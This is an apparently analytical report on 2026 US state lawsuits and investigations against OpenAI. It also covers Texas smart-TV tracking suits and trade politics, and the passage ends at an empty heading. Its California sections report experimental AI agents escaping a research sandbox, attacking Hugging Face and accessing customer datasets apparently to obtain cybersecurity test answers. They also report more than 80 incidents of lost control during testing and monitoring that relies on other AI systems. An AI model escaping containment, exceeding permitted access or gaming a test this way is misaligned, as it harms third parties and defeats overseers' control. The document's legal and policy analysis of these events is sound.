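Eleven American states sued OpenAI in 2026: Florida on 1 June, eight more on 14 October, Texas on 23 October and California on 16 November. They relied mainly on the kind of UDAP law that Texas and Nebraska had used against companies with ties to China. No one in these cases has to prove what Chinese law requires, so they are a clearer test of whether states can use consumer law to supervise AI safety. Anyone can download and test DeepSeek's models, but OpenAI doesn't release the weights of its leading models, so a state that doubts their safety has to get most of its evidence from the company.

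### How a promise of safety becomes a deception claim

Florida law treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to that consumer's detriment. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) cites public claims by OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that safety is core to the company's mission, that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers, and that GPT-5 is like carrying a team of PhD-level experts in your pocket. It contrasts these claims with cases in which the chatbot allegedly gave false answers, encouraged vulnerable users to harm themselves, or helped people plan violence. Florida also objects that OpenAI's advertisements don't mention hallucinations. DeepSeek settled a case in Italy over much the same omission with a permanent banner.

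Some of these statements are weak grounds for a lawsuit. American courts usually treat vague praise as puffery, sales talk that no reasonable buyer relies on, and "core to our mission" may well qualify. Florida's evidence on reliability is also weak. The state cites a BBC-led study in which about 45% of chatbots' answers on world events contained errors, but that figure covers several companies' products, not ChatGPT alone.

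A more useful allegation for AI safety is that OpenAI falsely told the public it had tested ChatGPT adequately. To prove this, Florida would have to find out what tests the company ran, what the results were and how managers responded. A trial on this allegation would bring OpenAI's safety procedures into evidence, even though the legal question would be about advertising.

California has the most specific claim of this kind. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a research environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such experiments under strict control, with constant oversight, in secure "sandboxes" that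 the models could not leave. According to the state, OpenAI had in fact:

- deliberately left out or removed safeguards while it trained and experimented with the models;
- ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped;
- learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it, days later;
- failed to follow its own internal policies.

A court could decide each of these points from logs, emails and written policies, without first deciding how safe an AI model should be.

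The eight October suits focus on the chatbot. Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) lists the states as Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, then misled them about the danger of delusions, bad medical advice and encouragement to violence. Arizona alleges deception in its Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*. The suits also appear to address hacking, judging by the title of Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

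### What unfairness and public nuisance add

A deception claim is weak against a company that has said little. Florida therefore also accuses OpenAI of unfairness, and it lists selling a dangerous product "without adequate safety testing" among the unfair practices. To prove unfairness, the state must show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that the product's benefits do not outweigh. If a court agreed, poor testing would be unlawful even for a developer that had never promised anything. That would come close to a safety standard, but judges would have to define it case by case.

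California's Unfair Competition Law bans business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. Because it covers "unlawful" practices, the state can use it to sue over violations of other statutes. Those could include California's AI safety law, in force since January 2026, which requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, could also enforce the AI safety law directly, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But the title page of his complaint cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance provision.

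A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the whole community shares, such as blocking a road or polluting a river. Nuisance law fits escaped agents better than consumer law in one respect, because the owner of a computer that an agent attacks may never have used ChatGPT or read anything OpenAI said about it. The remedy also addresses future harm, since the state asks the court to order the defendant to abate the nuisance, which means removing the hazard.

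California's courts have extended nuisance law to products before. In 2017 an appeals court upheld a judgment against three manufacturers that had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing its dangers. Courts elsewhere have been more cautious. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, partly because it did not want nuisance to become a general law of dangerous products.

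Bonta's case is harder to make because the documented damage is fairly small. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, apparently in search of the answers to a cybersecurity test. The state relies heavily on possible future harm. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports the state's fear that agents could interfere with power grids, hospitals and banks. OpenAI says it has since tightened its testing environments, so the state will probably have to show that the hazard continues.

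Four days before California sued, four nonprofit groups brought a private suit under the same Unfair Competition Law against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) treats unplanned attacks by AI agents as an industry-wide problem. Bonta's suit is less likely to fail before a court considers the merits, because only private plaintiffs have to show that they lost money or property as a result of the practice they challenge.

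### What investigators have learned from the companies

California announced an investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month, according to the state Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI then acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing, whereas it had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, according to *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua, that cites the complaint.

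This is the best evidence so far that states can use consumer law to uncover facts about AI safety. Within weeks, a state inquiry roughly tripled the number of known incidents. But the two figures are hard to interpret without a common definition of losing control. Many of the undisclosed incidents may have been minor, and OpenAI may have looked harder for them than its competitors did.

OpenAI gave the state a number but few details. The state alleges that the company refused to describe all the incidents it knew of, and answered the subpoenas mostly with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) treats this alleged obstruction as central to the suit. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and will keep sharing information.

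The lawsuit came about seven weeks after the subpoena, a short time in which to produce a large number of documents. Suing gave Bonta access to discovery, in which each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can punish a party that withholds material. The public may see little of that material, though, because companies often get courts to seal confidential documents, and a settlement could end discovery early.

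Florida can also get information through a criminal investigation. It opened one into OpenAI in April, two months before it sued, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. Platformer reports that 42 states, led by New York, are also investigating the company's product safety and privacy practices.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal law against unfair or deceptive practices, began its own investigation in the summer of 2026. The agency confirmed it on 30 September (Bot Mutiny, *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks*, 2026). On 14 October, it sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, which Curi first reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026) and CBS News also covered in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic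 and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) relays the account of Curi's single anonymous source, who says each demand runs to more than 50 pages. According to the source, the FTC wants records of security incidents and safeguards, along with the companies' marketing materials and privacy policies. That combination suits a deception case. The source also says the agency plans to question executives and send demands to outside AI organisations.

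CBS had earlier reported that the FTC would seek information from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for developers. Records from an outside tester would be valuable because the developer did not write them. But developers may give fewer testers access if a tester's notes can end up in a lawsuit.

Even an incomplete answer from OpenAI is much more than Texas is known to have obtained in its inquiry into DeepSeek, in which it sought documents from Apple and Google. OpenAI's offices and executives are in San Francisco, and the company cannot tell a California judge that another country's law forbids it to comply.

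### Who can judge the evidence

Documents are of limited use to an office that cannot interpret them. The Hugging Face attack came to light because Hugging Face detected it, and OpenAI and other outsiders then identified further incidents. State investigators learned the larger total by asking for it. They are not known to have tested any of OpenAI's experimental models, and would find it hard to do so without the company's help.

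Judging whether OpenAI monitored its experiments properly takes specialised knowledge. According to Johnson, METR and similar groups have told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch models during tests, or try to restrain the models with written instructions. An investigator would therefore have to assess how often one AI system misses another's misbehaviour, which is difficult even for researchers in the field.

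California's complaint lists eight state lawyers under Bonta's name and no private firm. *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) reports that Texas has hired outside lawyers, as it has for much of its prominent technology litigation. They include Ashley Keller, who regularly represents the state, and Tony Buzbee, who defended Paxton at his 2023 impeachment. Private firms can supply trial lawyers and pay expert witnesses, but the attorney general's office loses much of that expertise when the case ends. In some earlier technology cases, Texas paid outside firms a share of what they recovered, an arrangement that rewards firms more for a large penalty than for years of inspections.

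Neither arrangement shows how many engineers an office employs or how much it can spend on testing. Paxton created a privacy enforcement team in 2024 and said it was set to become the largest in any state, but enforcing rules about notices and consent mostly takes lawyers. New York is better placed to lead the 42-state investigation because its attorney general employs data scientists. The FTC has had an Office of Technology since 2023. Evaluating an unreleased AI model still requires more than analysing data about a product, and the states seem to recognise this, since Texas and Florida both want independent outsiders to do it.

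### What the states have asked for and what courts have granted

The requests vary, but they all go beyond correcting advertisements.

| Plaintiff | Limits sought on AI development | Other orders sought | Maximum civil penalty per violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | No new models without independent guardrails | Keep minors off ChatGPT | $10,000 |
| Eight states | Limits on testing advanced models and, in some suits, on models that improve themselves | Changes to ChatGPT; deletion of user data | Up to $50,000 |
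| Texas | Approval of new models by a court-appointed evaluator | Block minors' access | $10,000 |
| California | An end to the alleged unsafe testing; abatement of the nuisance | Restitution; surrender of profits | $2,500 for each defendant |

Stan (2026) reported in *Stop calling it safe* that Florida asked for a temporary injunction in late September so that the limits would apply before any trial. Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026) describes the limits on testing in the October suits. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) notes that only some of those suits seek to restrict self-improving models.

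No court is known to have granted any of these orders by early December 2026, and no judge or jury has found that OpenAI broke the law. The main reported ruling was about which court should hear Florida's case. OpenAI tried to move it to federal court, but in September a federal judge in Fort Pierce sent it back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Florida had prepared for that dispute by stating in its complaint that it was making no federal claim. The complaint cites the federal children's privacy law only as a standard for judging what is unfair under state law.

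The Texas proposal comes closest to real supervision of a developer. A court would appoint OpenAI's evaluator, whereas Temu chooses its own auditors. The evaluator would also act before a release, in time to prevent harm. But the DTPA contains no standard for a safe AI model, so the evaluator or the judge would have to invent one. A state trial court in Collin County could then decide which models OpenAI releases nationwide, since the company is unlikely to build a separate one for Texas.

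The demand about self-improving models is even harder to enforce. Platformer, quoting Reuters, reports that some states want to bar OpenAI from developing them unless it can ensure they are "aligned with human values". Courts generally require an injunction to state exactly what it forbids, and researchers have no agreed test for whether a model meets that standard. A judge could more easily order OpenAI to keep experimental agents off the internet, log what they do and report every escape within a fixed time.

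Penalties alone may have little effect on OpenAI, which Florida says is worth more than $850 billion. If a Californian court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the maximum penalty would be $400,000. It would be far larger if the court counted a violation for every Californian who saw a misleading assurance. Florida has also sued Altman personally, which might change an executive's behaviour more than a fine on the company would.

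None of the suits has progressed to compliance monitoring. The FTC has the most experience with it, because its settlements often last twenty years and require regular outside assessments, with penalties for violations. But the agency has only begun to collect documents.

### How OpenAI has answered

OpenAI has defended the chatbot mainly by pointing to its protections for young people. After Florida sued, the company said that minors need significant protection and that it had industry-leading policies, according to *Florida takes OpenAI to court*. In its reply to the eight states, it said that no system is perfect and listed parental controls, break reminders and models adapted to users' ages. It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August.

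Platformer expects OpenAI to argue in court that the First Amendment protects what ChatGPT writes, and that the people who were harmed were already in crisis. The speech defence is more likely to succeed against the claims about the chatbot's answers than against California's suit, because breaking into another company's computers is not speech. The argument about users already in crisis is more relevant to Florida's negligence claims than to a deception claim, which depends on what OpenAI told people.

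Responding to California's suit, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said that Bonta "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified. Suing only one lab may be unfair if others have the same problem, but that has no bearing on whether OpenAI's assurances about secure testing are true. The company had publicly reported the incident on 26 August and acknowledged that its models had got past controls meant to isolate them and had compromised parts of its own research systems. It promised tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) reports that the state still wants a court to order changes to the company's practices.

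### Whether the cases against Chinese firms prepared the way

Arkansas, Iowa, Nebraska and Texas had sued Temu before they sued OpenAI, and Texas filed both suits in the same county court. Florida describes ChatGPT as a service that people pay for partly with their data, much as Indiana's appeals court had described TikTok.

These overlaps do not establish that the earlier cases supplied the staff, precedents or methods for the OpenAI suits, because an attorney general would use the same statute, and often the same courthouse, against almost any company. Platformer identifies the litigation against Meta, an American company, as the template for the eight suits. A New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties for telling the public that its platforms were safe for children when, the state argued, it knew they were not. In August 2026 a judge ordered a further $567 million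 in relief. The Meta litigation is a much stronger precedent than any of the cases over ties to China, none of which is known to have produced a ruling that a company deceived anyone.

The states have borrowed from one another. Paxton's press release on OpenAI repeats a passage of Florida's complaint almost word for word, including its list of harms and the phrase "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race". Texas can reuse Florida's arguments with little effort, but it also takes on any weaknesses in them.

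### Using consumer law to supervise AI

An attorney general can use these laws, without waiting for new legislation, to compel a company to hand over documents it would not publish voluntarily. California's total of more than 80 incidents shows that this can produce important information quickly. The laws also cover new products. Florida applied one to a chatbot in June, and California applied the same kind of statute to escaped research agents in November.

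Lawsuits under these statutes mostly come after the harm, however. Florida sued after deaths and California after an attack. An injunction can prevent a repetition, but persuading a court to impose one takes a serious failure. AI development also moves much faster than litigation, so a model at the centre of a case in 2026 may be obsolete before trial.

Deception law can also discourage companies from talking about safety. California uses OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade, as evidence that the company knew of the danger. Texas begins its complaint with a 2015 remark attributed to Altman that AI will probably lead to the end of the world. A developer's lawyers could reasonably conclude that it is safest to say less about risks and make fewer promises about precautions. California's AI safety law reduces this problem for the largest developers by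 requiring them to publish their safety frameworks, but most states have no such rule.

The protection also depends on where a person lives, because the test for deception and the maximum penalty differ from state to state. OpenAI could eventually face several evaluators, appointed by different courts, who disagree about the same model. The company says it wants policies for the whole industry, which would serve its commercial interest but also address a real weakness of state enforcement.

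### Federal attempts to override state AI law

Congress and the White House have both tried to limit what states may do about AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. A compromise in the Senate would have spared general consumer statutes, including UDAP laws, as long as they did not place an undue burden on AI systems. The compromise collapsed, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

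In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws it considered too burdensome and withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. It asked the FTC to explain when federal consumer law overrides state rules that make an AI model alter truthful answers. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the task force would have to persuade judges. It has a weak case against a UDAP law passed decades before ChatGPT. It would have a better case against a court order that put a state-appointed evaluator in charge of approving new models, because that would closely resemble state AI regulation.

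Barmann notes that a comprehensive AI bill supported by OpenAI and Anthropic was still pending in Congress in November 2026. If it passes, its effect on these suits will depend on its wording. Preempting only state statutes written specifically for AI would not affect UDAP laws, but a ban on any state requirement for model development could block much of what Texas and Florida want.

The Supreme Court has dealt with a similar conflict over tobacco. Federal law bars states from regulating cigarette advertising on the basis of smoking and health. In *Altria Group v. Good* (2008), the Court ruled 5–4 that smokers could still sue under Maine's UDAP law over the word "light", because the duty not to deceive applies to every seller and is not based on smoking. By that reasoning, even a broad federal AI law might stop states from deciding which models OpenAI may release but still let California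 punish a false assurance about secure testing.

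## Equal treatment, election politics and trade bargaining

The suits against OpenAI show that states will use consumer law against an American AI company. They don't show whether states treat Chinese companies more harshly for the same conduct, because Temu, DeepSeek and OpenAI face different accusations. Texas provided a closer comparison in December 2025, when Paxton sued five television makers over the same practice. Hisense and TCL are Chinese, Samsung and LG are South Korean, and Sony is Japanese.

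### Five television makers and one practice

The practice, automatic content recognition (ACR), uses software in the television to take a digital fingerprint of the picture and sound, match it against a library of known programmes and advertisements, and report the result. The manufacturer can then sell a record of what a household watches. In its account of the Hisense petition, PPC Land reports that the set captures the screen every 500 milliseconds, even when the picture comes from a games console or a laptop.

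Texas's central DTPA claim against all five companies is that buyers never gave meaningful consent. The state says Hisense labels the software "Enhanced Viewing Service" and reveals its real name only after more than twenty clicks. Setup offers one prominent choice, Accept, and turning the tracking off later requires finding a setting several menus deep. The state estimates that this affects 470,000 Texas households, or about 1.27 million people.

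The suits against Hisense and TCL add allegations about Chinese law, according to Alston Privacy. Hisense states in its terms that it "may transfer" personal information to China, and Texas argues that it should have told buyers it must do so if the government asks. This claim has some basis in Hisense's conduct, since the company wrote the terms. Texas also warns in its petition that Beijing could use viewing records to compromise Texan judges and officials. That allegation is much more speculative, and it applies to some extent to every brand, because a foreign government could buy similar records from a data broker. The technology isn't distinctively Chinese either. According to PPC Land, Hisense began using ACR in 2019 through a company that later became LG's advertising business.

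In its petitions, Paxton's office calls Sony's televisions a "mass surveillance system" and Hisense's "Chinese-sponsored surveillance devices". It does not reserve its strongest language for Chinese firms, since it also described Roblox, an American gaming company, as a "digital hellscape". Bracewell and Syed, whose law firm defended Google against Texas, quote all three phrases.

Paxton's public statements single out the Chinese firms more clearly. The headline of *CONSUMER ALERT* (Texas Attorney General's Office, 2025) warns about "CCP-Aligned Smart TVs", meaning sets from makers aligned with the Chinese Communist Party. The text lists all five defendants and gives general instructions for turning the tracking off. A Texan with a Samsung TV could reasonably have concluded from the headline that the warning did not apply to their set.

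### Restraining orders and settlements

Texas asked for temporary restraining orders, which would stop the data collection for a short time before a fuller hearing. The results by company were:

| Company | Home country | Restraining order | Position in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hisense | China | Granted on 17 December 2025 | Pending |
| TCL | China | Refused on 19 December | Pending |
| LG | South Korea | Refused on 19 December | Settled |
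| Samsung | South Korea | Granted on 5 January 2026, withdrawn the next day, refused on 9 January | Settled |
| Sony | Japan | None reported | Pending |

The only order that lasted was against a Chinese company, and The Record's *Smart TV manufacturer ordered to stop collecting viewer data* calls it the first of its kind. But nationality does not explain the results well, because TCL is also Chinese and a judge denied Texas's request for an order against it. Bloomberg Law's *LG, TCL Get Early Wins in Paxton’s Illegal TV Spying Litigation* (2025) reports that judges in two counties refused the orders against LG and TCL on the same day.

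Whether the judge had heard from the company explains the outcomes better. The Hisense judge granted the order on the state's application alone, as the DTPA allows in an emergency. The Samsung judge did the same by mistake, before he discovered that a hearing was due. He refused the order after the hearing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Samsung Defeats Texas’ Bid to Halt TV Tech Following Court Error* (2026). Texas won twice before a hearing, against one Chinese company and one Korean company, and lost after all three hearings.

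LG also challenged the court's jurisdiction, arguing that Texas had identified no misleading statement aimed specifically at Texans. Google had won with a similar argument in a Texas appeals court in January 2025. The state dropped the LG case on 23 December, before the judge ruled, and refiled it in another county six days later, according to Bloomberg Law's *LG Again Faces Paxton Data Recording Case Following Texas Refile* (2025). Paxton was not lenient with LG, even though it is from an allied country.

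The settlements fit a theory of unequal treatment a little better. Samsung agreed in February 2026 to add disclosures and consent screens. FOX 7 Austin's *Samsung updates TV data consent settings after Texas sues over 'spying'* notes that the deal does not ban the software and that Samsung denied breaking the law. LG had settled on similar terms by May, when the two Chinese companies and Sony had not. If two of the five companies had settled at random, there would be a 30% chance that both were non-Chinese, so this pattern is very weak evidence. The Chinese companies may also have been less willing to settle, or Texas may have asked them for more. Temu did settle in October, but on much heavier terms than disclosures and consent screens.

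In its settlement with Texas, LG promised not to transfer viewing data to the Chinese Communist Party in any form, a term that National Law Review's *Texas Obtains Smart TV Privacy Settlement With LG* (2026) calls unusual for a consumer privacy case. The promise requires almost nothing of a South Korean company and helps Texans less than the consent screen does, but it let Paxton mention Chinese surveillance in his announcement.

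The experiment also compares Chinese companies only with other foreign ones, because none of the five defendants is American. Texas did not include Vizio, an American brand that Walmart owns, perhaps because regulators had already acted against it. In 2017 the FTC and New Jersey accused Vizio of tracking 11 million televisions second by second without consent. *4 Times Smart TVs Were Accused Of Collecting User Data Without Consent* (Hood, 2026) describes the settlement, in which Vizio paid $2.2 million and accepted an order to obtain viewers' express consent. Regulators applied this rule to an American company almost nine years before they applied it to Hisense.

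Nebraska's choice of defendant is harder to justify. On 25 November 2026 its attorney general, Mike Hilgers, sued TCL over the same practice. His announcement, carried in KVSH's *Attorney General Hilgers Files Suit Against TCL For Illegally Spying On Nebraskans* (2026), presents the suit as one of a series about ties to China, alongside those against TP-Link, Lorex and the distributor of Dahua and Hikvision cameras. It mentions no action against Samsung, LG or Sony. Hilgers also complains that TCL uses the money from viewing data to undercut its competitors' prices. Selling data to subsidise hardware is common in the industry. By 2021 Vizio was earning more profit from data than from televisions, according to PPC Land. Hilgers may have a sound case against TCL, but his complaint about prices is better suited to a trade petition.

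### Wider comparisons and studies of bias

European regulators have taken similar action against Western companies and companies founded in China. Ireland fined Meta more than twice as much as TikTok under the same rule on data transfers. Italy's privacy authority blocked ChatGPT two years before it blocked DeepSeek, and its consumer authority brought the same charge against the French company Mistral as against DeepSeek. On the same day in September 2025, France's data protection authority announced fines of €325 million for Google and €150 million for the Chinese-founded retailer Shein for placing advertising cookies without valid consent. Google's fine also covered advertisements in Gmail, so the two amounts are not directly comparable.

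These are all individual cases, and anyone can pick the ones that suit an argument. The best systematic studies are of European merger control, where companies must report large deals, so researchers can see the deals that regulators allowed as well as those they challenged.

Nihat Aktas, Eric de Bodt and Richard Roll published one such study in 2007, using share prices. A merger expected to raise prices for customers should help the merging companies' rivals and lift their shares, while one expected to create a tougher competitor should lower them. A regulator that cares about consumers should therefore worry about mergers that lift rivals' shares. In the study's sample of deals from the 1990s, the European Commission was more likely to intervene against a foreign buyer when the market expected European rivals to suffer, which looks like protectionism.

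A 2018 study by Anu Bradford, Robert Jackson and Jonathon Zytnick reached the opposite conclusion. They tested whether the buyer's nationality helped to predict a challenge in more than 5,000 mergers reported between 1990 and 2014, after controlling for other features of the deal. They found no evidence that the Commission systematically used its power against foreign or American buyers. Their sample is much bigger and covers more years, so it deserves more weight, although it can't exclude favouritism in a few famous cases.

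Neither study is easy to apply to privacy or consumer law. No company submits its misleading statements to the attorney general for approval, so researchers cannot see the violations that nobody pursued. A study would have to sample apps or devices regardless of the maker's nationality, test them all for the same fault, and check which makers had faced enforcement. No one appears to have done this for American states or European data protection authorities.

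### Paxton, Musk and the Senate race

Paxton was running for the US Senate while his office brought these cases. He published the Temu settlement on 16 October 2026 and sued OpenAI a week later, eleven days before the election. An elected attorney general always has some reason to time announcements for voters, so the dates alone prove little.

Paxton's choice to sue OpenAI raises a more specific difficulty, because the company competes with Elon Musk, who was funding Paxton's campaign. Musk's chatbot, Grok, had drawn criticism for letting people make pornographic deepfakes from photographs, including those of children. Klibanoff reported on the day of the suit that Texas had taken no action against Musk, while California's attorney general had opened an investigation into Grok. Paxton does not appear to have explained why he acted against OpenAI and not Musk.

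Paxton has a good defense for suing OpenAI. Florida had sued the company in June, and eight more states had sued nine days before he did, including Arizona, whose attorney general is a Democrat. He could have brought the case without any encouragement from Musk. His decision to leave Grok alone is much harder to explain. Paxton accuses OpenAI of failing to protect minors, and producing sexual images of children is about as serious a failure of that kind as a chatbot can have. A court will probably never examine that decision, because there is no case against Musk's company in which anyone could raise it.

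### What a new attorney general could change

Nathan Johnson, a Democrat from Dallas, won the race to succeed Paxton as Texas attorney general and takes office in January 2027. *Democrat Nathan Johnson inherits GOP legal machine as Texas AG* (Klibanoff, 2026) reports that he is the first Democrat elected to the post since 1994 and that he plans to review cases he says Paxton politicised. In *Texas’ new attorney general wants to focus on consumer protection* (Asch, 2026), he says he wants to rebuild the office. This doesn't suggest that he will abandon the technology cases, which are formally consumer protection cases.

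The state of Texas is the plaintiff, so the suits do not end when Paxton leaves. Johnson can continue them, settle them or withdraw them with a short notice, as Paxton did with LG. He can also amend the petitions. In the TP-Link case, he could keep the claims about flawed firmware and drop the passages about the Communist Party. The state would then have less of a story to tell a jury, but it would also face less risk from a preemption defence.

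His decisions will be useful evidence about the cases. If a Democrat with no stake in Paxton's career reads the files and continues the suits, it will be hard to call them a campaign stunt. If he quietly drops them, sceptics will say they were right, although he might only have other priorities for his lawyers. An investigation of Grok would fill the most obvious gap in Paxton's record, but Musk could then complain that a Democrat was punishing him for funding a Republican's campaign.

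Johnson's election changes nothing in Nebraska or Florida, where attorneys general have built whole programmes around ties to China.

### TikTok's sale and the tariff talks

Federal officials have more bargaining power with Beijing than a state attorney general does, and they have used it more. The law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok took effect on 19 January 2025. It let the president extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, and only if a sale was already well advanced. Trump instead ordered the Justice Department five times between January and September not to enforce the law.

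Trump openly linked the delay to trade. In March 2025 he said he might reduce tariffs on China to win Beijing's approval for a sale of TikTok. An agreement was close in early April, but China withheld its approval after he announced steep new tariffs. American and Chinese negotiators settled the outline at trade talks in Madrid that September, and the sale closed on 22 January 2026.

Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX each took 15% of a new American joint venture. The remaining terms left a good deal with ByteDance:

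- It kept 19.9% of the venture. The law treats a company as under a foreign adversary's control once owners from that country hold 20%.
- It still owns the recommendation algorithm and licenses it to the venture, which is supposed to retrain it on American users' data.
- Its own TikTok business kept advertising, online shopping and the app's connection with the rest of the world, while the venture took over data security and content moderation.

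The law also requires a sale to rule out any cooperation with ByteDance in operating the recommendation algorithm. A licence looks like a form of cooperation, at least while the venture depends on ByteDance's code. But Congress let the president decide whether a sale qualifies, and Trump had declared in September that this one did.

The government's handling of TikTok can reasonably be defended. Congress wanted a sale more than a ban, a deal of this size takes time, and American officials had to talk to Beijing because China had to approve the export of the algorithm. Moving the data to Oracle's control also addresses the concern on which the Supreme Court relied. However, the government had told the justices that ByteDance's control was a grave threat to national security, then left that control in place for another year while the president offered lower tariffs in exchange for a deal. This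 strengthened the evidence for suspecting that TikTok was a bargaining chip from the start.

### The shelved measure against TP-Link

The same thing may have happened to TP-Link. The Commerce Department had been considering a ban on sales of its routers, and the FTC had investigated whether the company was hiding its ties to China, according to Bloomberg Law's *TP-Link Sued by Texas in First of Several China Spying Suits* (2026). On 12 February 2026, Reuters reported that the Trump administration had paused the proposed ban and several other measures against Chinese technology before a planned meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping. Reuters relied on unnamed sources, so the motive is less certain than with TikTok, where Trump stated it himself.

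Texas sued TP-Link five days later. The timing helps Paxton in one way, because his suit clearly was not part of a federal negotiating plan and, if anything, got in the way of one. He could fairly say that states have to protect consumers when the federal government won't.

The reported decision to postpone a ban also gives TP-Link two arguments. First, if federal officials with access to classified intelligence could let sales continue for the sake of a summit, a jury may wonder how dangerous the routers are. Second, a state that continues its suit while the president is negotiating over the same company starts to resemble California in *Garamendi*, the case on Holocaust-era insurance. TP-Link's lawyers would still need to show that a suit about advertising conflicts with the president's policy, and a decision to postpone a ban, reported by a news agency, may not count as such a policy.

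### American complaints about European enforcement

American officials accuse Europe of treating their companies unfairly, the same accusation China makes against the United States. In February 2025 Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign fines and regulations that, in his view, unfairly target American companies. In August he said such rules completely exempted China's largest technology companies. In December his trade representative listed European firms that could face retaliation, including Mistral.

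Their best evidence is the distribution of cases. The EU's Digital Markets Act places special duties on the largest online platforms, and five of the seven companies that the EU has designated as gatekeepers under the Act are American (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft). American companies have also received most of the largest fines under the GDPR. European politicians also speak of reducing Europe's dependence on American technology, and American companies can quote these statements as evidence of hostility, as Chinese companies can quote Paxton's press releases.

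But a count of fines proves little unless we know who dominates the market. American companies run most of the largest platforms in Europe, so even a neutral law about large platforms would mainly affect them. Trump's claim about China is also wrong. ByteDance is one of the other two gatekeepers. When Ireland fined TikTok, less than four months before he made the claim, only Meta and Amazon had received larger fines under the GDPR.

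The United States has also used its own consumer law in this dispute. In August 2025 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, warned more than a dozen technology companies that they could be deceiving Americans if they weakened privacy or security to satisfy foreign governments. This is an ordinary deception claim, but in practice it meant that American firms might face legal trouble at home for obeying a European or British regulator.

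The rivalry with China can also become a reason to regulate American companies less. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, argues that governments and companies use fear of losing the AI race to justify dropping safety rules, and that Washington has pressed its allies to do the same. If officials cite China both as a reason to pursue DeepSeek and as a reason to leave OpenAI alone, Chinese and American companies will face different consequences for the same safety failure, even if every case against a Chinese company is sound. The state suits against OpenAI are the best evidence that this has not fully happened.

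### Chinese enforcement against American companies

The timing of regulators' cases has matched trade events more closely in China than anywhere else. Chinese regulators announced a competition investigation of Google on 4 February 2025, the day new American tariffs took effect, and the Financial Times reported in September that they had dropped it. That same month, while trade negotiators were meeting in Madrid, the regulators announced a preliminary finding that the American chipmaker Nvidia had broken competition law. In October they opened a case against Qualcomm, another American chipmaker. After Trump and Xi met at the end of that month, the White House said China had agreed to end its investigations of American chip companies.

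China has also used data and security law. In 2023 its internet regulator announced that the American memory maker Micron had failed a cybersecurity review, and barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying its products. The regulator published no technical details of the alleged flaws. Even the least detailed parts of the American file on DeepSeek seem more informative.

China's defenders can point out that its regulators also enforce antitrust and data laws against Chinese companies, and do so harshly. They fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) in 2021 for abusing its dominance of online shopping, and the ride-hailing company Didi 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) in 2022 for breaking data laws. The antitrust regulator also accused Qualcomm of a specific violation, buying an Israeli company without making a required notification, and Qualcomm may well have broken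 that rule.

The real problem is how the cases end. If a company failed to notify a merger, a deal between two presidents does not change that. When an investigation stops because of a tariff agreement, outsiders learn that the conduct was never the main concern, or at least that it mattered less than trade in soybeans and chips. Washington's handling of TikTok is open to the same criticism. The criticism applies less to the Texas cases, because Samsung, LG and Temu all ended theirs by promising to change their practices. It also applies less to the Irish case, which has continued through several changes in Europe's relations with both countries.

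### Whether a mixed motive matters

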